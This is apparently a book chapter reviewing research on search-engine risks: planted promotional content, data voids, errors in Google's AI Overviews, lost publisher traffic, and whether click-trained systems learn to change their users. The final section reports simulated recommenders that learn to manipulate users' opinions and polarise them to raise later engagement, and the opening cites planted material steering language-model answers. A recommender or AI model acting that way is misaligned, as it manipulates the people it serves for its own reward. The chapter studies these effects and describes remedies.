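*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-generated answers make hidden promotion more dangerous. Searchers can see who published each page in a list of links and which entries are advertisements, but an answer may combine promotional material from several sites into a single unlabelled recommendation. The paper cites a 2026 incident in China in which language models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after someone planted material for them to find.

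Their paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. It also explains why good measurements are scarce. It compares five academic methods, only one of which researchers had tested on live systems, using websites they had set up themselves. Marketing companies track live answers continuously but disclose little about their methods.

### Data voids

Ranking can also fail when few reliable pages exist for a query, which is called a data void. Poor or planted pages can then rank high because there are few better pages to outrank. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term, and he and the researcher danah boyd developed the idea in *Data Voids* (2018).

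One of their cases is Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas. Few people searched for its name before November 2017, when a gunman killed more than two dozen people at a church there. Searches then rose sharply before journalists had published much. Far-right activists spread false claims on social media that the gunman belonged to the anti-fascist movement, and some of these claims appeared in search results.

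A better ranking formula would have helped only a little in the first hours, because there were no reliable reports to promote and no earlier clicks to learn from. In a case like this, news coverage soon fills the void. Other voids last longer, particularly when a phrase is common among people who promote a false idea and almost unknown to everyone else. A search engine can warn that results are changing quickly or give more weight to established news sites, but favouring those sites can also hide an accurate eyewitness account.

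### When checking a story makes it more believable

Media literacy courses often advise people to search the web when they doubt a news story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, published in *Nature*. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were false or misleading.

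In the first experiment, about 3,000 people in the United States judged news articles published within the previous two days. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to search online before answering, and these people were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. This increase is relative, so if 30 people in 100 would have believed an article without searching, about 36 would believe it after a search.

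The other experiments gave similar results, including one in which the same people judged an article before and after searching. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but had a less consistent effect on belief in true stories from mainstream sources. It therefore increased belief in some true stories as well as false ones, but didn't help people tell them apart.

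To find out why, the researchers recorded people's searches and results with a browser extension. The effect was concentrated among people whose results included lower-quality sites. The wording of the search seems to have mattered a great deal. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. A headline often contains an unusual phrase that appears mainly on sites repeating the story, so searching for it can lead people into a data void.

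This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The researchers randomly chose who would search, but not what results they got. People who paste in a headline may also be worse at judging sources, so better results might not have helped them as much as the comparison suggests. The participants also searched because researchers asked them to, and someone who searches because they already distrust a story may read the results more critically. The finding is still a good reason to teach people how to search, not just tell them to.

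### Stereotypes in image results

Image searches can mislead people even when every picture is genuine. A search for an occupation shows photographs that publishers chose and the software ranked, and viewers may take them as a guide to who does the job.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the local languages of 37 countries. The results tended to contain a larger share of men in countries with more gender inequality, although the query didn't mention gender.

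They then tested how such results affect viewers. Nearly 400 people in the United States judged whether a man or a woman was more likely to work in each of four little-known occupations, such as peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter). At first, participants thought a man more likely in every case. They then saw image results showing either about 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. Those who saw mostly men kept their original view, while those who saw equal numbers reversed it. The balanced images also made participants' choices more equal when asked which of two candidates would be hired.

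Unfamiliar occupations were a sensible choice because participants had little prior knowledge to obscure the effect of the images. The effect would probably be smaller for familiar jobs such as nursing or lorry driving, just as biased rankings had less influence on voters who knew the candidates. The experiment measured opinions immediately after participants saw the images, so it can't show how long the change lasts or whether it affects real hiring.

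A search company can't easily decide the right mixture of men and women in its results. If 90% of the people in an occupation are men, results with equal numbers would misrepresent the present workforce, while results that match it could help to keep it mostly male. The choice is much easier for a query like "person", since about half of all people are women.

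## When the search engine writes the answer

Since May 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, its generated answers, above the links on many results pages. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that they spread from seven countries to 229 between 2024 and 2025. Ranking still matters because the model writes from pages the search engine retrieves, but a person who reads only the answer no longer chooses among those pages.

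### From query to paragraph

Google's answers come from a version of its Gemini model that works with the ordinary search engine. Google hasn't published every step, but systems of this kind generally work the same way. If someone asks which cold medicines are safe with high blood pressure, the software expands the question into several narrower queries, such as "decongestants blood pressure" and "ibuprofen hypertension". It retrieves and ranks pages for each query, then selects the passages that match best. The language model receives the question and these passages as text and writes an answer. The software also attaches links to pages meant to support the answer.

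Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the model use pages published after its training, and it gives readers sources to check. But the model can also draw on what it learned in training, so a sentence in the answer may not come from the retrieved passages.

An error at an early stage can reach the reader as a plain statement. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected Google's response to the query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" in December 2025, when the boxing match was due to take place later that night. The overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several pages it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account reported that he had won. No genuine report of the result could exist yet, so the joke was the only page that seemed to answer the question. A reader might have noticed the account's name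 in a list of links, but the overview left it out and added other links that made the claim look well supported.

A wrong spelling correction can spread in the same way. A person who asks whether "gpick" is safe to install will notice the mistake at once if the results are links about guitar picks, but it would be much harder to spot in a fluent paragraph about the safety of some other program.

Similar errors embarrassed Google when it launched the feature. Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) traces the feature's advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks to ironic Reddit threads. An overview also repeated the false claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim. The software had found and cited an academic text that debunked the claim, titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", but the model misrepresented its content.

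### How often an answer appears

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 13.7% of them produced an overview. Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5% of 5,000 queries sampled from real users. These figures are compatible, because half of the trending queries were about sport and Google says it holds back answers on rapidly changing topics. Grossman and colleagues also tried trending queries, and only 8.1% produced an overview. The 51.5% from real users' queries is probably closer to the rate in everyday use.

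The wording of a query strongly affects whether it produces an overview. In the trending sample, 64.7% of questions produced one, compared with 9.5% of other queries. For questions beginning with "how", the share was 84.3%. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may see more generated answers because they are more likely to type full questions.

Query wording may also explain why the two studies found different results for politics. Only 7.5% of trending political queries produced an overview, compared with 93.8% of the queries in which Grossman and colleagues asked what a named US politician was known for. Auditors who used only one of these sets could conclude that Google avoids political answers, or that it almost always gives them.

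Google can change these shares without announcing it. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found the share of Covid queries with an overview rose from 1% to 66%. They link the rise to a change in US government policy after Donald Trump returned to office. That is possible, but Google was also expanding overviews on every topic. Two snapshots a year apart can't show when or why the change happened.

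### Where the answers come from

Overviews and ordinary results often link to different pages. Grossman and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.18 between the links in an overview and those on the results page. Each list had about nine links, so they typically shared about three. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of results. The extra queries that these systems run could explain this, since a page may rank well for one of them and badly for the original.

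The evidence is less clear on whether the sources are better or worse, but it suggests that overviews use sources about as credible as those a typical searcher would have opened. Xu and colleagues scored credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. When they compared overviews with only the top link for the same query, the link scored higher, by 0.78 to 0.74. This comparison is the most useful because people mostly click near the top. Overview sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page links, but half of those links led to sites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and many of these were far down the page.

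Other studies are slightly less favourable. Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources in generated answers than in ordinary results. They also found that generated answers favoured the most visited websites, while Grossman and colleagues found the opposite. The studies used different queries and dates, and none is conclusive.

The sources cited in overviews also change more from one search to the next than ordinary results do. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment and measured how similar the two lists of sources were on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top positions. Ordinary results scored 0.86 and overviews 0.69. After a trivial edit to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", ordinary results fell to 0.74 and overviews to 0.49. When the sources changed, the text of the overview usually changed too.

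### False statements, missing support and poor sources

An answer can be false, true but unsupported by the cited page, or an accurate repetition of a bad source. Headlines often report studies of one of these problems as if they had measured all three. Most of the following examples come from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of an April 2026 *New York Times* report. The example about the Coachella music festival comes from Xu and colleagues.

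| Statement in the overview | Was it true? | Did the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame | No | No, the cited page listed him |
| A BBC podcast host is a champion hot-dog eater | No | Yes, in a hoax he had published himself |
| Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 | No, it was 1986 | Partly, one cited page gave both years |
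| Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS | The study did not test this | No, no cited page mentioned AXS |

A reader who clicked the link would discover the mistake about Ma, but clicking would only reinforce the one about hot dogs, which resulted from someone exploiting a data void. Google told the newspaper that most examples of this kind involved searches people wouldn't really make.

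Xu and colleagues checked whether the pages cited in 7,491 overviews supported what the overviews said. Their software split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims, and a language model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. It found support for 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages disagreed about the remaining 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon. According to the cited page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

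The estimate that 11% of claims lack proper support is probably too high for these queries, partly because the software didn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed before the researchers saved the cited page. Human checkers agreed with 98 of the 100 model verdicts they reviewed, so the comparison seems sound. Better sources did not reliably lead to better-supported claims, which suggests Google can't solve the problem just by choosing more reputable websites.

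The test in the *New York Times* report also measured whether the overviews were correct. Oumi, an AI start-up, searched Google for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

Support from the cited sources was much weaker. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that Oumi could check the sources of 1,609 of the later overviews, and only 39% of these were both correct and supported in every claim. Of the individual claims, 67% had support, well below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from the method. Oumi compared each claim only with the passage Google had highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page, so they would count a claim as supported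 even if the evidence was elsewhere on the page.

The newspaper also reported that correct answers lacked full support more often after the upgrade, rising from 37% to 56%. According to Webb's figures, this comparison rests on only 158 queries, and the percentages seem to be shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The decline in support still looks real, but the sample is too small to measure it precisely.

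Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's own corrected version, which addresses the complaint about errors but not the one about realism. Realism matters for the report's claim that Google produces tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of those answers wrong. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that every query is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Neither assumption is true, although even a small fraction of 51 million would be a great many errors.

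### Medical answers

In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that Google's AI overviews were giving people dangerous health information. One included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fatty foods, the reverse of what specialists normally recommend. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists warned that following this advice could make patients more likely to die. Search Engine Journal reports that another overview listed a Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. An official at the mental health charity Mind said that some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

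The liver-test answers show that leaving out a qualification can be as harmful as giving a false number. *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that Google displayed ranges for blood tests without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or medical history. Someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with the range, conclude that they were healthy and delay treatment.

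Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the overviews linked to reputable sources (Briefly, *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm*). It also said that its own clinicians assessed disputed cases (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Google removes some of its AI summaries*). By 12 January it had removed some of the summaries (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). Slightly reworded queries could still bring up an overview, so the removals seem to have addressed particular search phrases more than the underlying problem.

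Google also says that overviews include a notice when people should consult an expert. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports a later finding that the warning doesn't appear when people first see the medical advice, and is placed below the overview in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this.

Journalists' examples can't show how common such errors are. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in September 2026 with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of them. For every question, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. An answer might gain points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose them for recommending a double dose of warfarin,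 a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1, a language model, graded the answers.

The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Answers lost points for omissions as well as errors, so this doesn't mean that 62% of the overviews were wrong. They scored 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, and even under accuracy, most of the lost points were for missing content. The physicians had written their lists for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer.

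Physicians had listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 questions with an overview. More worryingly, 22.2% of those overviews made at least one of these claims. Overviews did much better in emergencies, where 94.9% of 413 answers referred the person to care with suitable urgency.

HealthBench questions average 44 words, far longer than most searches, but the main findings held when the researchers used only shorter questions. A bigger limitation is that they did not grade the ordinary results the same way. Someone who read the top five links might also have missed an important warning, so the study can't show whether overviews leave people better or worse informed than the links alone.

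Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had a usable link. Factual claims with no link made up 20.8% of all statements. They found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was. Overviews with no links scored about as well on accuracy as the rest. One possible reason is that the model writes partly from what it learned in training and the software finds matching links afterwards. If so, readers can learn little from the links about where the answer came from.

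### How people respond to generated answers

People still treat links as a reason to believe an answer. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which reference links increased trust in generated answers even when the links were wrong or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education and those who didn't work in technology. Together with the medical results, this suggests that links may make people more confident in a health answer without making the answer more likely to be right.

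Generated answers also have advantages. Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people needed for a task. People using these tools made fewer queries and, when the model was right, were about as accurate as those using traditional search. They relied on the model too much when it was wrong, but highlighting the parts of an answer in which it had low confidence reduced this over-reliance without slowing them down.

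The benefit is clearest for questions with short, easily verified answers. Someone who wants to know when a museum opened gains little from reading three websites. An accuracy of 91% on hard questions is also impressive. But for medical or financial decisions, the reader may need the exceptions that a short answer leaves out.

AI search answers can also shift opinions. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preprint posted in August 2026, reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants were randomly assigned to AI search answers that favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The bias strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own.

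People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were swayed less, just as Epstein's rankings had less influence on voters who knew the candidates. Participants who already trusted AI were also less susceptible to the bias, while those who thought machines were especially objective or accurate were more susceptible. The last two findings are hard to reconcile because the attitudes seem closely related, and other researchers would need to replicate them before anyone relied on them. The experiment compared biased answers only with one another, so it can't show whether biased answers or biased lists of links persuade people more.

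A biased answer puts its position in front of people immediately, while a biased list of results influences them only if they open the pages. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of overviews for debate questions began with a yes or a no, including on whether governments should reform immigration laws. Some of these overviews may have presented the other side further down, but many readers won't get that far.

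### Fewer visits to websites

When an overview answers the question, people have less reason to visit the pages it draws on. The best evidence is a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues summarise. Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links by 38% and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users did not report being more satisfied.

Earlier figures from the Pew Research Center showed a larger gap. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of those to pages without one, a relative difference of 47%. But Google shows summaries mainly for questions, which may attract fewer clicks anyway. The experiment avoids this problem by assigning summaries at random.

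Google's own account is more positive. Its May 2024 post *AI Overviews* says that user feedback showed higher satisfaction, that people were asking longer questions, and that those who clicked were more likely to stay on the page. *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) reports Google's statement in August 2025 that total clicks from its search engine had stayed about the same over the previous year, though the company published few details.

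Total clicks could stay the same if people searched more. Suppose overviews appear on half of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 38%, and that every search would otherwise get the same number of clicks. Clicks per search would then fall by 19%, and the number of searches would have to rise by about 23% to compensate. Publishers could also lose visits while other sites gained them. Google's claim is therefore compatible with the experiment, but it gives little information about how individual websites have fared.

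Xu and colleagues cite a study that attributes to overviews a 15% fall in visits to English Wikipedia articles, and mention a travel blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic. They also found that at least half of the pages cited in overviews carried advertisements, which earn money only when people visit the page. At the time of their study, publishers could keep their pages out of overviews only by using controls that also affected how those pages appeared in ordinary search.

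If enough publishers stop publishing, the model will have fewer good pages to draw on. Xu and colleagues warn that overviews might then rely more on social media posts, become less accurate and further weaken the incentive to do original reporting. No one has yet measured this whole cycle, though its first step, the loss of visits to publishers' sites, is well established.

### One text in place of ten links

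A list of links shows people that there are several sources, and often that they disagree. In 2025, a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and read in the overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. A newspaper headline directly below it mentioned the mystery surrounding that death. He noticed the contradiction because the links were still there, and would have had no reason to doubt the answer if he had seen it alone.

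Pattison and colleagues argue that the effort of comparing sources, which people often dislike, can help them find better information. For example, a searcher may find a point they hadn't considered in a headline from an unfamiliar website. Aral and colleagues found that generated answers were less varied than ordinary results on every topic they tested. They also cite experiments in which people using a language model asked for and read a narrower range of views. This loss of variety matters for questions on which informed people disagree, but not for those with one right answer.

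Fewer clicks also leave the search engine with less evidence about which pages are useful. If clicks fall by 38%, a page needs about 1.6 times as many searches to collect the same number of clicks. For a query that only ten people type each month, click data was already too sparse to distinguish two decent pages, and overviews make it sparser.

As with automatic spelling correction, a missing click is hard to interpret, because people who believe a wrong answer leave without clicking, just as satisfied readers do. Google could get better evidence by having people check a random sample of its answers against reliable sources, including answers nobody had complained about. It could also withhold the overview from a small share of searches and see which pages people choose without it. That would show only what they prefer to read, though, and a person with a rare liver condition may not know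 which page is right.

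## Whether a search engine can learn to change its users

A search engine that learns from clicks can get more clicks by finding better pages. In principle, it could also get more by changing what users want so that they are easier to satisfy. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility in recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles in a feed, but search engines learn from similar data.

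Steering happens only when training favours a version of the software because the way it changes users raises that version's score. Most influence on users is not steering. A biased ranking can shift a voter's opinion, but the shift is a side effect because nothing in the software's training depends on it. The feedback loop in the currency-converter example is also an accident, and it makes nobody easier to satisfy.

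Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate steering from learning by splitting a new model's performance into two parts. They use prediction error, but the same split works for clicks:

clicks after launch = clicks from users as they are now + extra clicks because the model changes users

A search engine can get more clicks by learning to fit its users' current behaviour or by steering them to behave differently. When a company retrains a model on fresh data, it looks only for a better fit to the behaviour in that data. If people's behaviour responds weakly enough to each new model, repeated retraining settles on a model that scores best on the data its own use produces. Another model might get more clicks by changing users, but plain retraining doesn't search for it.

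### Why the horizon matters

Suppose policy A serves people's present interests and gets 0.5 clicks per session, while policy B narrows their interests to a few subjects that are easy to serve. Policy B gets 0.4 clicks in the first session, when people don't yet want what it shows them, and 0.7 in each later session.

| Sessions counted | Clicks under A | Clicks under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
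| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

A system that counts clicks only from the present session picks A, and one that counts clicks from two or more sessions picks B. The incentive comes from the horizon, the length of time over which the objective adds up clicks, so the narrowing can happen without anyone intending it.

Many learning systems count all future sessions but give each one only γ times the weight of the one before. B then has the higher total if

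0.4 + 0.7γ/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ), or γ > 1/3

Real interests probably change more slowly than this. If B gets 0.4 clicks per session for the first k sessions and 0.7 after that, its total clicks overtake A's only after 1.5k sessions. For someone who searches once a day and whose interests take sixty days to change, B overtakes A after ninety days.

A longer horizon can also protect users, because people who dislike what a system does to them may leave. If everyone given A returns for a second session, B does worse than A over the two sessions when more than one in seven of B's users don't return.

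### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The system may change what its users want, as policy B does, or who its users are. Suppose 90 of 100 users ask common questions and 80% of them find what they need, while the other ten ask rare questions and 30% of them do. The overall success rate is 75%. If those ten users stop using the search engine, the rate rises to 80% without any improvement in the results.

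Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts, which is what its designers want. Krueger and colleagues focused on shifts that raise a system's score in a way its designers did not intend. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner doesn't act on it, for example because it optimises only for immediate rewards. They built very simple environments to test whether a different training method would make the learner act on the incentive.

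In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction is zero for both. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. The program can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger error now.

The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the program plays against its own previous move:

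| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses a full point in the next round. Cooperating therefore resembles policy B, since it gives up points now to create a better situation later. Despite the names, the researchers wanted the program to defect, because its training was supposed to make it maximise only the current round's score.

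Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that selects among learners, using population-based training. This method runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, many learners failed. Each learner still updated only on immediate results, but the outer loop kept those doing well when it compared them, including some benefiting from their own earlier investment.

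The same thing could happen with policies A and B. Suppose a company runs twenty short-sighted ranking models, each with its own group of searchers, and after ten sessions keeps the model that got the most clicks in the tenth. If one model happens to behave like B while the others behave like A, it wins 0.7 to 0.5, even though its own training counted only present clicks.

The incentive can also return without selection over a longer period. Some learners failed even when the outer loop compared them after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates in one round is likely to have cooperated in the round before, and so to be benefiting from it now. A standard learning algorithm with no outer loop also failed in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

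The researchers tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner gives up immediate reward to improve one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. In most settings, this reduced failures in the two tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners.

It did not help in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that type, and their chance of returning changed with how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. This shows that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the objective stays the same. It isn't evidence that real readers change in this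 way, because the researchers built these shifts into the simulation.

### Simulated recommenders that steer

A system that plans ahead can find such an incentive without an outer loop. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. In the paper, user tampering means that such a system manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later.

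A system could learn to tamper with users' opinions if its recommendations can change those opinions and the changed opinions bring more reward. It has learned to tamper if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. Researchers can simulate that world but can't create it with real people, so learned tampering would be hard to prove in a deployed system.

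In the simulation, the recommender offered each of five invented users 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

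With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, before returning to left-wing ones, which they now clicked more often. If ten right-wing articles were enough to raise the "strong left" user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40% to 75%, showing them would mean three fewer clicks, and about nine later recommendations would make up the difference. The recommender used this strategy with every user except the centrist.

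Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect on research about social media but simplified it greatly. They also used a learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, while large commercial systems have no such guarantee. The experiment shows that a capable learner will exploit such an effect if it exists and increases its reward, but it doesn't measure how often real recommenders do so.

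Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to check a recommender for steering before a company launches it. A model learns from past behaviour how users' preferences change, then predicts how they would change under the new recommender. Because it is hard to say which changes are bad, the researchers compare the predictions with the user's initial preferences and with those the user would develop if the recommender showed items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Training then rewards the recommender for choosing items that would also suit the user under both of those sets of preferences.

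The table gives average scores over a simulated series of recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users came to choose things that their earlier selves would not have wanted. The short-sighted one also changed users' preferences, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender did much better when measured against both reference points, but its engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

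The penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of on the simulated users. This matters because a company could not safely let an untested system experiment on real people. However, the learned model overstated how well the unpenalised recommender performed. The simulation also strongly rewarded the recommender for steering users, because they chose less randomly when they held some preferences than when they held others.

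Neither reference point is ideal. A penalty based on initial preferences would hold back someone who becomes interested in politics on their own, a problem Kasirzadeh and Evans raise about similar remedies. The random reference point would make little sense in search, because showing someone random pages for a medical question wouldn't reveal how their interests would have developed without a search engine. A ranking that ignores click data might be a better comparison.

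More recent theoretical work considers how users can respond to recommenders. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations so that their opinions don't drift too far. It draws on the psychological theory that opinions tend to return to a baseline after a temporary change. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) considers groups that coordinate to give high ratings to items they want the system to promote. A platform that measures success by total engagement has little reason to resist these inflated ratings, because they count as a gain. Both papers concern recommenders, and both assume that people know or suspect what the system is doing to them.

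### What Google's search team tries to maximise

Neither these studies nor the company documents discussed below show a web search engine learning to change its users so that they become easier to satisfy. The company documents do show that Google has pursued long-term goals for search and measured long-term changes in its users.

The most detailed evidence on those goals is Gomes (2023), a trial exhibit containing emails that Ben Gomes, then head of Google Search, exchanged with colleagues in February 2019. Google's finance staff wanted about two million more daily desktop users in the United States and one million more in Germany. Shashi Thakur, one of Gomes's colleagues, refused to commit to a precise number because his team could not directly optimise it. He called daily users a "tracking metric". His team instead improved things that tended to go with more daily users.

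Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. The team wanted people to return to the mall often and each store visit to be efficient, even if people looked at fewer products. Similarly, better search results might reduce the number of queries in the short term but increase it later. The team was developing a new measure, the number of "journeys" (tasks a person pursues through several searches) per daily user.

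This is a long horizon, but in 2019 people seem to have planned over it more than software did. Executives set goals, engineers proposed features, and the company checked whether use rose. This kind of outer loop is slow and includes people who can object. In November 2018, Gomes warned in an email released as Gomes (2023) that the company needed to think of growth in terms of user benefit first, and gave excessive notifications as an example of something that could do long-term damage.

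The emails also show that a short horizon can be dangerous. In *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was 'too involved with ads'*, Goodwin quotes Gomes as writing that Google could easily raise the number of queries by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. People would then have to search again. Gomes testified that Google would never do this, and the company later adopted a measure based on groups of queries. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point from experience at Microsoft. When a search engine gets worse, people search more at first but eventually go elsewhere. Bing has therefore judged live tests partly by sessions per user, which counts how often people come back.

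### Live tests as an outer loop

A company that launches whichever version does best in a live test is selecting among versions, much as population-based training selects among learners. Whether this could favour policy B depends on how long the test runs and whether each user keeps the same version throughout.

In a two-week test, someone who searches daily has fourteen sessions. If B narrows people's interests after one session, it wins by 9.5 clicks to 7. If the change takes sixty days, B loses because the test ends long before the benefit appears. B also loses if the company reassigns people to versions each day, which works like context swapping because almost everyone who gets B on a given day has been using A until then.

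Google has used both designs to measure changes in users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes tests of how the advertisements on Google's results page affect people's willingness to click on later ones. One group of browsers got a changed system every day for about three months. Each day, a new second group, drawn from browsers that normally got the old system, also got the changed one. Both groups saw the same system on that day, so any difference in behaviour came from their earlier experience. Policy B would get 0.7 clicks from the first group and 0.4 from the second, so 0.3 of its clicks would come from changing users.

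The researchers found that people became more willing to click on advertisements after seeing better ones and less willing after seeing worse ones. They used the results to build models that predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, and they added these predictions to the objectives for Google's advertising system. From 2011, the auction for choosing advertisements also took account of how showing each one would affect people's future behaviour. Google later cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), attention to user satisfaction also made business sense.

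This is the closest documented case to the toy example. Google measured how its results page changed people, then optimised part of the page with that change in mind. This was probably good for searchers, who saw fewer and better advertisements. But an objective that rewards willingness to click does so whether people trust advertisements because they have improved or no longer notice that they are advertisements. Google's models covered changes in the number and ranking of advertisements, but not in their appearance, which the researchers found much harder to predict.

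Less is known about the ordinary links. Google's emails from May 2019, published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), include a plan to launch several changes separately, so that the company could measure the effect of each, and then run search ranking experiments. The emails don't show how long those experiments ran or whether people stayed in the same groups. All these documents predate the language models that now write answers on the results page.

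### Why a query leaves less room than a feed

A feed chooses both the subject and the items a user sees. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation could show right-wing articles to a left-wing user for as long as that served its objective. A person who types "bus times" into a search engine has chosen the subject, and will notice at once if the results are about something else. Slides published by the US Department of Justice describe Google's basic business as users asking and Google answering. They also treat the ten links as an implicit question to the user about which result is best, and a click as the answer. This works well for learning what people want, but gives the software few chances to introduce a new interest.

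People also search when they need something and then stop. Steering users means losing some clicks now to get more later, which is risky if the person may not search for anything related for months. These differences follow from how the systems work, but measuring how much they matter would take an experiment.

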